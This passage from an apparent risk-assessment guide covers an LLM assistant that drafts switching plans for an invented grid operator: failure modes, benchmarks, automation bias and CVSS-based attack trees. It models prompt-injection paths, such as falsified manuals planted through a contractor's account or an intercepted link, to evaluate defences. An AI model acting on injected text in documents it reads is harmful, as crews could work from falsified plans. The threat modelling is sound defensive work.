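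In exchange, the operator takes on work that the provider used to do. It has to buy and maintain specialised computers, find people who can run them, and check every package and model file for tampering. It would probably be using a weaker model that resists prompt injection less well. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems fall behind on security updates. A storm that brings down the internet connection can also flood the server room.

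Local software may also depend on outside services. Castellanos reports that CISA advises planning for the licensing servers that some systems need before they can be restored. If the model's software checks its licence over the internet each time it starts, a restart during isolation could leave the operator unable to use its own model.

An operator could keep a small local model as a backup in case the cloud fails. The operator would then have to test both systems, and the weaker local model would take over when intruders are most likely to have altered the documents it reads.

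For version 1, a cloud model with a well-practised manual fallback seems the better choice, because the operator needs engineers who can write plans by hand whichever way it hosts the model. Local hosting makes more sense if the operator can't write even its urgent plans by hand, or if its manuals are too sensitive to send to anyone. Confidentiality is the stronger reason, since it applies every day and not only in a crisis.

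### Whether people can still do the work

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They cite no studies, but other fields provide evidence of this.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In those examinations, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

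Pilots have a longer record of working with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If the same is true of switching, an engineer who has relied on the assistant for two years will still know how to fill in a plan, but may be less able to keep the state of the network in mind while working out which line is still live.

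New engineers may never acquire that ability. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with a plain chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely removed the harm. An equivalent assistant at the invented operator would ask a trainee which disconnectors feed the bay before showing a draft.

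None of these studies involved switching engineers, and school exams are very different from substation work. But they all found that people can perform well with a tool while their ability to work without it declines. The operator won't see this decline in its everyday results because the assistant's help hides it. The decline also weakens the engineers' review of the drafts, because checking a plan against a diagram takes much the same skill as writing the plan.

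Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and it needn't take much time. If engineers wrote one plan in ten by hand before seeing the assistant's draft, the invented operator would spend about 400 extra hours a year, a tenth of the 4,000 that the assistant saves. The law firm Crowell, summarising CISA's advice on recovery, says that operators should practise the move to manual operation in exercises and drills as well as documenting it. At least one exercise a year should take place with the document store and the login service switched off, so that engineers practise for isolation.

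## Failure modes: how the system goes wrong without an attacker

A wrong draft from the assistant is harder to notice than an outage, because it arrives on time and looks like a correct one. Before deployment, an assessor lists the possible failure modes and asks whether somebody would spot each of them in time.

EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative plans a shared risk framework for utilities that will cover failure modes, T&D World reports. Until it appears, operators have to write their own lists. This is how one might look for the invented switching assistant:

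| Failure mode | Example | Who would notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
| False but plausible statement | The draft names a disconnector that doesn't exist | The engineer, on looking it up, or the control room, on failing to find it |
| Omitted step | The draft leaves out one of two disconnectors | The engineer, on comparing the draft with the diagram, or the crew, on testing for voltage |
| Correct answer from an outdated document | The draft matches a manual from before the bay was rebuilt | The engineer, if the draft shows the manual's date, or the crew, as above |
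| Different answers to the same question | Two engineers describe one job and get different plans | Nobody, unless someone compares the two |
| Misread unit or equipment name | The draft isolates line 11 for a job on line 1 | The engineer, on checking the work order, or the crew, on reading the labels |
| Late output | The draft arrives ten minutes before the crew is due to start | The engineer, at once |
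| Excess alerts | Warnings appear on drafts that have nothing wrong with them | The engineers, within days, though they may respond by ignoring warnings |
| Decline as operations change | Drafts overlook new batteries that can feed a line from its far end | Whoever counts the engineers' corrections, after months |

False statements are easier to catch than omissions. If a draft plan names disconnector D7 and the bay has no D7, the engineer can catch the error by looking for D7. To catch an omission, the engineer has to work out what the plan should contain.

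A misread name can produce a plan that is internally consistent but wrong. For example, a draft may isolate line 11 correctly while the crew drives to line 1. Misread units are sometimes easier to notice because the same error appears throughout. If version 2 confuses Coordinated Universal Time with local time, every request it files will be off by the same number of hours, and planners will probably see the pattern within a day.

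Different answers to the same question can all be acceptable, because a job often has more than one safe order of steps. The operator could use this variation by requesting each draft twice and having software highlight the differences. Agreement between the two drafts is only weak evidence that they are correct, though, because drafts based on the same outdated manual will share its mistakes.

A late draft is dangerous mainly because somebody then has to review it in a hurry. Too many warnings also weaken the review. Suppose 8 of 400 drafts contain a dangerous error, and the assistant attaches a warning to 90 percent of those and to 10 percent of the rest. The engineers will see about 46 warnings, only about seven of them correct. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead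 to further human error.

The slowest failure to appear is model drift, which the agencies describe as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike the data it learned from. The hypothetical assistant can get worse even if nobody changes the model or the manuals, because the grid changes. For example, once customers have installed batteries along a line, the line may stay live after the substation has disconnected it, and older manuals won't mention that.

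### Error rates on power-sector tasks

EPRI published the first results from its benchmark of language models on utility questions in December 2025. Ninety-four experts contributed more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics, and each model answered every question three times, according to the American Public Power Association. The leading models got 83 to 86 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. When EPRI removed the answer options, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on average. The top models scored 46 to 71 percent on expert-level questions.

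Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give scores for individual models, with hard questions counting three times as much as easy ones. With web search, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 88 percent on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored 67 percent and Grok 4 scored 52, a large difference that didn't appear in the multiple-choice results. The open-ended results are more relevant to the invented operator because its engineers will ask the assistant for a plan without listing options.

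Those models are now about a year old, but EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which is updated as new models are tested, still reports lower accuracy on open-ended and expert-level questions. In the original tests, web search raised scores by only 2 to 4 percent. EPRI Journal cautions that average gains like this can hide failures caused by irrelevant or misleading sources, and advises utilities to test the retrieval step separately. The hypothetical assistant's average score could likewise improve while its drafts for a few recently rebuilt bays got worse.

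Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026), in *PS-HalluBench*, wrote 200 questions by hand to test how models fail at power-system analysis. Ten models answered each question once, without tools, and got 39 percent right overall. That average includes several small models that a utility would be unlikely to choose for engineering work. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 73.5 percent right:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | All ten models |
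|---|---|---|
| Calculating quantities and finding the best option | 60% | 31% |
| Saying what connects to what | 70% | 30% |
| Finding breaches of operating limits | 62.5% | 22% |
| Judging whether an assumption in the question is valid | 87.5% | 55% |
| Recognising whether there is enough information to answer | 87.5% | 59% |

The last row combines two very different results. Across all ten models, 78 percent of the answers were correct when the question contained enough information, but only 41 percent when it didn't. Such a model may write a switching plan for a bay even if the document store has no current diagram of it. The operator should have ordinary software check that a current diagram exists before the model starts drafting.

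When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified data on how the test networks were connected, it answered 39 of the 40 connection questions correctly, up from 28. Without that data, most of the questions required the model to recall a standard test network from its training. A switching plan also depends on knowing how the network is connected, so the operator would probably gain more from giving the assistant a current network model than from renting a slightly better language model.

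Calculation tools also helped, though less clearly. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 chose where to connect small generators to a local network. It found the best answer in 20 percent of cases alone and in 70 percent when it could test its ideas over five rounds with a power-flow solver, a program that calculates voltages and currents. A simple rule of thumb using the same solver was right in 55 percent. The model typically took more than seven minutes with the solver, while the rule of thumb took a fraction of a second.

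*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the assistant's search through manuals and equipment records. It uses generated records for 761 imaginary devices, including almost 25,000 inspection reports, fault reports and other documents, and asks 300 questions that require evidence from several of these records. A model might have to find an inspection report, work out which measurements it refers to, and then analyse the readings taken afterwards. Each model had 50 tool calls and five minutes per question. The best of nine recent models scored 74.2 percent. Performance varied at every stage, from finding the evidence to submitting the answer, so an operator couldn't tell from a low score alone whether to fix the search or change the model.

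*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. It tested seven models on 46 simulated grid conditions in which the power-flow calculation fails to find a solution, which can be a sign of voltage collapse. The models had to make the calculation solvable by adjusting generators, transformers and other voltage equipment. When they had to write out all their actions in advance on a grid with 89 nodes, Claude Opus 5 fixed 47.8 percent of the cases and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.6 percent. Both fixed every case when they could try actions in a simulator first.

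The perfect scores have limits because Mansutti and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and a solution could count as successful even if some voltages were outside the normal range. The models also couldn't switch lines in or out, which is most of what a switching plan involves. More elaborate software sometimes made results worse. DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 63 percent of the cases as a single agent but only 15.2 percent when three copies shared the work, and it often failed to return an action in the required format.

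None of these studies measures how often a model writes a dangerous switching plan. A single accuracy figure would also not distinguish an unnecessary disconnector, which wastes a few minutes, from a missing one. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in grid security studies by adding a penalty for "false-safe" answers. The operator should do the same when it tests its own drafts.

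### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine each part of a system to work out how it could fail, what would happen as a result, and how anyone would find out. Reliability engineers have used it for decades on aircraft, cars and industrial equipment.

For the invented assistant, the team might begin with the program that turns contractors' PDF files into searchable text. It could drop the last row of a table that runs over a page break. If that row lists the second disconnector, the model never receives it, and the draft will accurately reflect an incomplete document. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the fault. The team could have the program count the rows before and after conversion, or have someone check the converted tables.

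The search program could return the manual for a neighbouring bay with a similar name. Filtering by the bay's identification number before searching the text would fix this. The web page that displays the draft could cut off a long plan after its thirtieth step, and an engineer might approve it without seeing the steps that return the line to service. Showing the total number of steps at the top of the page would help.

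FMEA is good at finding dull faults like these, which people tend to overlook when they are worrying about hallucinations. It is less suited to the language model itself, because a model can be wrong in many different ways, whereas a row conversion either works or fails. An entry like "produces incorrect text" is too vague to help the team find a remedy, so the team would do better to give each failure mode in the catalogue its own entry.

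Because FMEA usually considers one part at a time, it can also miss accidents in which every part works. Suppose the assistant drafts a correct plan to disconnect a line so that a crew can work on it, and an engineer reviews the plan properly and approves it at 10 a.m. At noon, a fault elsewhere forces the control room to supply a hospital through that line. At 2 p.m., the control room carries out the plan as approved and disconnects the hospital.

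### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from losses such as a death or a blackout. A team diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, the team then asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it, give it in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

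Applied to one step of a plan, reconnecting the line after the work, the questions give these answers:

| Question | How the action could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Given? | The control room reconnects the line while the crew is still working |
| Withheld? | The plan has no reconnection step, so the line stays out and the next fault cuts off a town |
| Mistimed? | The line returns after the evening peak has already overloaded its neighbour |
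| Misordered? | The control room reconnects the line before the crew has removed its earthing connections, causing a short circuit |

The team then looks for how each could happen, including when no part is broken. In the hospital case, the control room needed to know at two o'clock whether the conditions behind the plan still held, but it received no update. The operator could give each approval an expiry time, or require the control room to compare the plan with the live network before the first step. By asking the same questions about version 2, the team would find that the system shouldn't file an outage request before an engineer has approved the plan, because planners could arrange other work around a job that may not go ahead.

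STPA has the opposite weakness. It requires a team to look for causes, but not to examine the software part by part. The team might record that "the assistant has an incomplete list of disconnectors" and stop there, without considering page breaks in PDF files as a possible cause.

Doing STPA first makes sense for the assistant because it identifies the actions that could hurt someone. The team can then apply FMEA to the parts that supply information for those actions and spend less time on the rest.

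### What approval by an engineer catches

Nearly every failure in the catalogue relies on the engineer to notice it. The expected number of dangerous plans that get past the engineer is

plans × share with a dangerous error × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose the invented operator writes 400 plans in a busy month and 2 percent of the assistant's drafts contain a dangerous error, which makes eight dangerous drafts. If engineers catch 90 percent of them, an average of 0.8 get through, or about four over five such months. If engineers catch 70 percent, the average rises to 2.4 a month.

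These numbers should be compared with the risk when engineers write the plans themselves. Suppose they make a dangerous error in 1 percent of plans, and a colleague catches 90 percent of those. Of 400 plans, 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.4 dangerous ones would get through on average. With the assistant's eight dangerous drafts, letting only 0.4 through means missing no more than 5 percent, so reviewers would have to catch 95 percent instead of 90 percent to keep the operator as safe as it is now.

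The control room and the crew make their own checks, so not every faulty plan that gets through hurts somebody. They check handwritten plans too, so these checks don't change the comparison unless one kind of error is easier to spot on site.

The comparison also depends on the error rates, which nobody knows before testing. If the assistant made dangerous errors in only 0.5 percent of drafts, there would be two in the busy month, and reviewers who caught 90 percent would let through 0.2, half as many as today. But if they caught only 80 percent because they trusted the assistant more, they would let through 0.4, the same as today, despite the better drafter.

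### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking, either by accepting what it recommends or by overlooking what it fails to mention. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. Both groups could get the information they needed from the instruments, but the students with the aid apparently checked them less carefully. The engineer faces the same test when the draft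 omits a disconnector that the diagram shows.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

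These rates don't carry over directly, because grading an X-ray is a matter of judgement, whereas an engineer can check a plan against a diagram. But they suggest that catching 95 percent of dangerous errors is an ambitious assumption. If engineers caught only 46 percent, about 4.3 plans with dangerous errors would get through each month, roughly ten times as many as without the assistant.

A more accurate assistant could make reviewing harder, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If 2 percent of drafts contain a dangerous error, an engineer who reviews 40 drafts a week will see one about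 every nine days. At 0.2 percent, that becomes one about every three months.

Engineers could mark the isolation points on the current diagram before they see the draft, and software could then compare the two. Their answer then can't depend on the assistant's, whereas telling them to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem. If marking the diagram takes six minutes per draft, it would take 40 hours in the busy month, a tenth of the time the assistant saves if each draft saves an hour. It would also slow the long-term loss of skill that makes engineers worse reviewers.

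### Should a language model ever make safety decisions?

CISA and its partners judge that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information. They add that automated decisions may change over time and that failures may spread faster when actions are more tightly linked.

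The approval figures weaken the argument that the engineer, not the model, makes the decision. If engineers catch 70 percent of the model's dangerous errors, the other 30 percent remain in the plans they approve.

Better models could weaken the agencies' first reason, because reliability can improve. The agencies also give no figure for how often people get such decisions wrong, and a model that made fewer fatal mistakes than engineers would be hard to refuse on safety grounds. But if engineers catch 70 percent of errors, the assistant becomes worse than engineers working alone once it makes a dangerous error in more than one draft in 300. Fixing 46 out of 46 simulated cases is far too little evidence that it meets that standard, and test results would only partly carry over to a new model version.

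Formal checks of the output are more promising. Software that compares a plan with a current model of the network could also apply formal safety rules. It would work out which equipment is live after each step and reject any plan that leaves the worksite connected to a source of power. Trashchenkov (2026) notes in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that a plan can read well and still disconnect the wrong part of the network, and that the error may only appear when a program recalculates the result. This is a good reason to prefer formal checks to reading the model's explanation.

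Railway engineers have tried a similar arrangement. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes software that checks data for the European Train Control System against formally written rules. In its proposed design, a language model plans, the checker gives the verdict and an engineer confirms it. The paper also points out that the checker can't enforce a rule nobody has formalised, and that a wrong rule will let errors through. Trashchenkov found a similar problem in his own work when a test run exposed a bug in a checking program that earlier checks had missed.

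Suppose such a checker stops 80 percent of the dangerous drafts. Of the eight in the busy month, 1.6 would reach the engineers. If the engineers catch 90 percent of those, 0.16 get through, compared with 0.4 today. But if they come to rely on the checker and catch only 70 percent, 0.48 get through, more than today. The operator could also run the checker on handwritten plans, which would cut the number of dangerous ones that get through from 0.4 to 0.08. The operator could therefore get much of the safety gain from the checker without using the assistant.

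A good checker wouldn't really overturn the agencies' judgement, because the model would propose plans and the checker and engineer would decide on them. Such a checker could justify letting a model draft plans that would be too dangerous to delegate without one. Better models alone don't yet justify this, since nobody has measured their error rate on real switching plans.

The checker also has to get its facts from sources other than the assistant. If the assistant misreads line 1 as line 11 and passes that name to the checker, the checker will confirm that line 11 is safely isolated, and the plan will pass. The checker should take the location of the work directly from the work order and the breaker positions from the control room's own data.

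## Ranking risks: attack paths, scores and their limits

In December 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a review of 17 government assessments of AI risk. The assessments covered all 16 sectors that the United States treats as critical infrastructure, plus elections. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the number that carried out each of six activities:

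| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

All 17 identified uses of AI, but GAO found that none evaluated the level of risk, meaning likelihood and harm together. Most described the harm, but only one gave any likelihoods. This helps explain the last row, because it is hard to match remedies to risks without knowing which risks are large.

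The hypothetical operator could get stuck at the same point. It now has a diagram of attack routes, a table of dependencies and a list of failure modes, but no way to decide whether to fix the contractors' portal or the PDF converter first.

The agencies had only 90 days, and DHS didn't ask them for likelihoods in its template. Officials also cited a lack of historical data on AI in these sectors. More time and a better template would not have supplied that data, and a single utility has even less of it.

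DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood. The department agreed to fix this and set a target of March 31, 2025. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new target of March 31, 2027. The government had paused the underlying infrastructure policy for a review, and DHS said nobody could develop new sector assessments until the review ended. Operators that want their AI risks ranked before then will have to rank them themselves.

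### Matrices and paths

Many companies rank risks with a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other. Suppose the invented operator scores likelihood from 1 (less than once in 1,000 years) to 5 (more than once a year), with scores 2, 3 and 4 each covering a tenfold range in between. It scores consequence from 1 (a few lost minutes) to 5 (a death) and multiplies the two scores.

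A wrong date that leaves a crew waiting at a substation might happen several times a year and waste half a day each time. It scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, which multiply to 10. A fatal switching accident expected once in 200 years scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, which also gives 10, but few people would treat the two risks as equal. The scores only rank likelihoods and consequences. A consequence of 5 isn't two and a half times as bad as a consequence of 2, so the product has no clear meaning. Each likelihood score also covers a wide range of frequencies. Events expected once in 110 years and once in 900 years get the same score, although the first is about eight times as frequent.

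A matrix is still a reasonable summary for accidents, if the operator has estimated their rates and keeps the original figures. It works less well for attacks, because nobody knows how often someone will alter a manual and because a matrix usually lists each risk separately. The contractor's stolen password, the altered manual and the engineer's missed check could appear as three moderate risks, even though they are steps in a single attack that could kill someone.

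Rating attacks one at a time causes a similar problem. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) classified fifty attacks on language models and rated them for schools and universities using DREAD, which scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The attacks it rated critical include direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the malicious instruction. In a university, thousands of students may be able to type into the system. At the invented operator, only the switching engineers can, so an outsider would first have to take over an engineer's account or computer, a step that the rating for the attack alone doesn't include.

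In path-based methods, an analyst traces an attack from the first foothold to the final harm and estimates how hard each step is. The analyst can do this before deployment, without any record of past attacks. But these estimates do not measure how often an attack will happen. In the earlier formula for added risk, difficulty affects S, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and does not directly affect A, the number of attempts.

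### Building the tree

An attack-defence tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it below, with defences attached to the steps they obstruct. For the invented assistant, the goal might be "a crew works from a falsified plan". The steps below it would include getting text to the model, for example through a contractor's account, and then the injection itself. A second login factor for contractors would be a defence attached to the account step.

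Nagaraja and Bahsi drew three such trees for their healthcare assistant. The attacker's goals were to interfere with medical procedures, leak health records, and block access to records. They divided each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, which uses it. This division is useful because different teams are often responsible for defending against each stage. For example, a network team can make accounts harder to steal, while the application's developers can make the model harder to manipulate.

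The trees are meant for the design stage, when an operator doesn't yet know which software versions it will run or which flaws they contain. A tree needs only a sketch of the system and a list of threats, such as the one the STRIDE questions produce.

### Scoring a step

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step with part of version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams widely use to rate software flaws. The exploitability score is

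E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether success depends on special conditions, such as rare timing | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; ordinary account 0.62; administrator 0.27 |
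| UI, user interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

A higher E means an easier attack. The maximum is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, for an attack that works over a network and needs no account, special conditions or help from a user.

To choose the values, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a publicly catalogued software flaw that resembles the step and copy its ratings. If several fit, they take the one with the highest E. If none fits, they adapt the ratings of a similar flaw and record why. This ties the scores to real flaws, but those flaws are in other companies' products, and two analysts could reasonably choose different ones.

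They then combine the steps. If the attacker can choose between alternatives, the combined score is the maximum, because the attacker will take the easiest. If the attacker needs every step, it is the minimum, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. The foothold and the execution are both necessary, so

E(path) = the smaller of E(foothold) and E(execution).

Another rule sets the attack complexity of the execution step. It is low if most of the possible footholds have low complexity, and high otherwise, including when there is a tie. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a fragile foothold makes the next step harder as well.

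Impact enters only once, at the goal:

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + E(path), rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a high loss counts as 0.56. (This A is not the number of attempts.) An attacker can use one stolen password to reach several goals, so adding impact at every step would count the same harm more than once.

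### The prompt-injection path

For prompt injection against the healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi identify five footholds. Malware on a user's computer is the easiest and scores highest, at 3.89. A stolen user account and a malicious user both score 2.84, an intercepted web session 2.22, and a stolen access key 2.07. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection keeps low complexity and also scores 3.89, as does the whole path.

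The attack's goal is to interfere with medical procedures, which is scored as a high loss of integrity alone. The impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score and rounding up gives a total of 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then represent each defence as a change in one or more factors and recalculate:

| Defences | Easiest foothold | Injection | Path | Score | Cost level |
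|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Guardrails on the injection step | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The guardrails clean up incoming text, keep untrusted text in marked fields and restrict attempts to override instructions. They reduce E by 43 percent, but this figure comes entirely from changing "low" to "high" in the formula. Nobody attacked the healthcare assistant to see whether the guardrails worked. The adaptive attacks Nasr and colleagues ran against published defences suggest that an operator should test its guardrails before counting the 43 percent reduction.

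The table is more reliable for showing where effort would be wasted. Protecting only the users' computers leaves the stolen account and the malicious user at 2.84, so the attacker switches to one of those. Once all five footholds are at 1.62 or below, making the injection harder doesn't lower the score further.

The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and combine engineering work, new infrastructure, day-to-day operation and inconvenience to users. The levels only rank costs, so level 4 may cost twice or fifty times as much as level 2. An operator therefore can't divide the fall in E by the cost level to measure value for money.

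### Why so many paths score 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored 15 attack branches across the three goals, and 13 of them came out at 7.5. They attribute this to two modelling choices. They focused on attacks that anyone can carry out over a network, which tend to have an exploitability score (E) of 3.89, and they gave each goal a single high impact, which always scores 3.60. The two add up to 7.48, which rounds to 7.5.

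The maximum rule adds to the clustering, because one alternative at 3.89 puts its whole group at the top of the scale. A branch with one easy foothold therefore gets the same score as a branch with five.

Nagaraja and Bahsi respond that equal scores don't mean equal risks, and that the fall in the score after adding defences matters more. That is fair, and scores do spread out once defences are in the model. But an operator can't use the scores to decide which of 13 undefended paths to deal with first. It would need another criterion, such as the severity of the outcome or the number of paths a single defence would obstruct.

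CVSS impact also doesn't measure physical harm. A falsified switching plan that kills a worker counts as a high loss of integrity, with an impact of 3.60. An intruder who copies, alters and locks the operator's document store causes high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with an impact of 5.87. If an ordinary contractor's account is the hardest step in both attacks, the fatal one scores 6.5 and the one on the document store scores 8.8. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest redoing their analysis with CVSS version 4.0, which lets analysts take safety into account. Until then, the invented operator should compare scores only between paths that end in the same harm.

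### An extra route that lowers the risk

Suppose an attacker can plant text for the invented assistant to read only through a contractor's account. This step requires an ordinary account and no special conditions, so it has an E of 2.84 and low complexity. The injection has an E of 3.89. The path takes the smaller E, 2.84, and its total score is 6.5.

An analyst then notices that an attacker could also intercept the link between the application and the cloud provider and change the text on its way. This needs no account but does need unusual conditions, so its E is 2.22 and its complexity is high. The easiest foothold is still the contractor's account at 2.84. But there is now one foothold of low complexity and one of high complexity, and under the tie rule the injection gets high complexity. Its score becomes

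8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22.

The path's score falls from 2.84 to 2.22, and the total falls from 6.5 to 5.9. The lower scores imply that the attacker is less dangerous, even though the attacker has gained an option and lost none.

By assuming high complexity, the tie rule makes the attack look harder and the risk smaller. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the rule conservative, but a conservative assumption in risk assessment normally overstates the risk. The contractor's account is just as easy to steal, and a manual uploaded through it works just as well, even if somebody could also intercept the link.

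The same thing happens in one of the paper's examples, where one foothold scores 2.8 with low complexity and another scores 1.6 with high complexity. The paper describes the majority as free of ties, although one against one is a tie, and sets the injection to high complexity, with a score of 2.1. The path therefore scores 2.1. Without the harder foothold, the injection would score about 3.7 and the path 2.8.

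The rule can also lower a path's score when a defence leaves an equally easy route open. If contractors could send manuals either through the portal or by email, and both routes scored 2.84 with low complexity, the path would score 2.84. If the operator then secured only the email route, raising its complexity to high, the path's score would fall to 2.22, even though an attacker could still use the portal as easily as before.

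For the invented operator, the rule would also hide the benefit of a good defence. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a second login factor as a requirement for administrator privileges, which lowers the score for the contractor's account from 2.84 to 1.23. Under their rule, the path's score stays at 2.22 because the tie had already lowered it to that. An operator that relied on the path's score would conclude that the second factor wasn't worth buying.

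### A repair

Making ties default to low complexity would fix the example with two footholds. The rule would still fail if the analyst found another difficult route, because high complexity would then outnumber low by two to one and the path's score would fall to 2.22 again.

A better repair is to score each route from start to finish, using its own complexity for the injection, and then take the maximum:

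E(path) = max over routes i of min[E(foothold i), E(injection with the complexity of foothold i)].

The route through the contractor's account scores 2.84, the smaller of its two step scores, 2.84 and 3.89. The route through the intercepted link scores 2.22, because both of its steps score 2.22. The result is the maximum, 2.84, so the new route doesn't change it. Under this formula, a new route can never lower the result, because adding a number to a list can't lower its maximum.

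The repaired formula also shows what each defence achieves. The last defence in this table is certificate pinning, in which the application accepts only the provider's known digital certificate:

| Defences | Contractor's account | Intercepted link | Path, original rule | Path, repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.84 |
| Second login factor | 1.23 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
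| Second factor and pinning | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The repaired formula still treats a fragile foothold as making the next step harder, but only for attackers who use that foothold. An operator could instead leave the injection's complexity unadjusted, which would be simpler and would never give a lower risk than the repaired formula.

The repaired formula gives the same path scores for prompt injection in all five rows of Nagaraja and Bahsi's comparison, because wherever the majority rule raised the injection's difficulty, the footholds were already more difficult than that. The flaw is a danger to operators who apply the method to their own systems, especially systems with only two or three ways in, where ties are more likely.

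### What the repaired score leaves out

Even with the repair, the score can't measure the value of an engineer's approval. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent approval as a user interaction, which multiplies E by 0.62/0.85, a 27 percent reduction. This is the same whether the reviewer catches 95 percent of errors or approves everything. For the invented assistant, approval would lower the injection's score from 3.89 to 2.84. The contractor's account already limits the path's score to 2.84, so approval wouldn't change it.

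A false plan from version 1 needs an engineer's approval and a false outage request from version 2 doesn't, yet both paths have an E of 2.84. An operator that relied on E alone would see no reason to keep the approval step. In the healthcare case, Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend human approval for high-impact actions, even though it doesn't improve on the score that the other defences achieve.

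The minimum rule also counts two equally strong barriers the same as one, even though the crew's voltage test and the padlocks on the disconnectors, if independent, fail together far less often than either does alone. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this feature of the rule as an advantage because it stops an organisation from paying twice for the same reduction. That makes sense when one defence merely duplicates another, but less sense for a live conductor, where the second barrier exists because the first will occasionally fail.

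Logging, alerts and regular changes of access keys don't affect E either. Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately leave these measures out because they limit the damage from a successful attack without making the attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi still count the measures as reducing overall risk, so an operator needs to assess them separately.

Ranking only attack paths leaves out accidents, which is the largest omission for the switching assistant. The outdated manual involves no attacker, so it has no exploitability score, but in the invented figures it leads to about one bad approval every two years. It is probably the most frequent route to the operator's worst outcome.

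### Finding paths with language models

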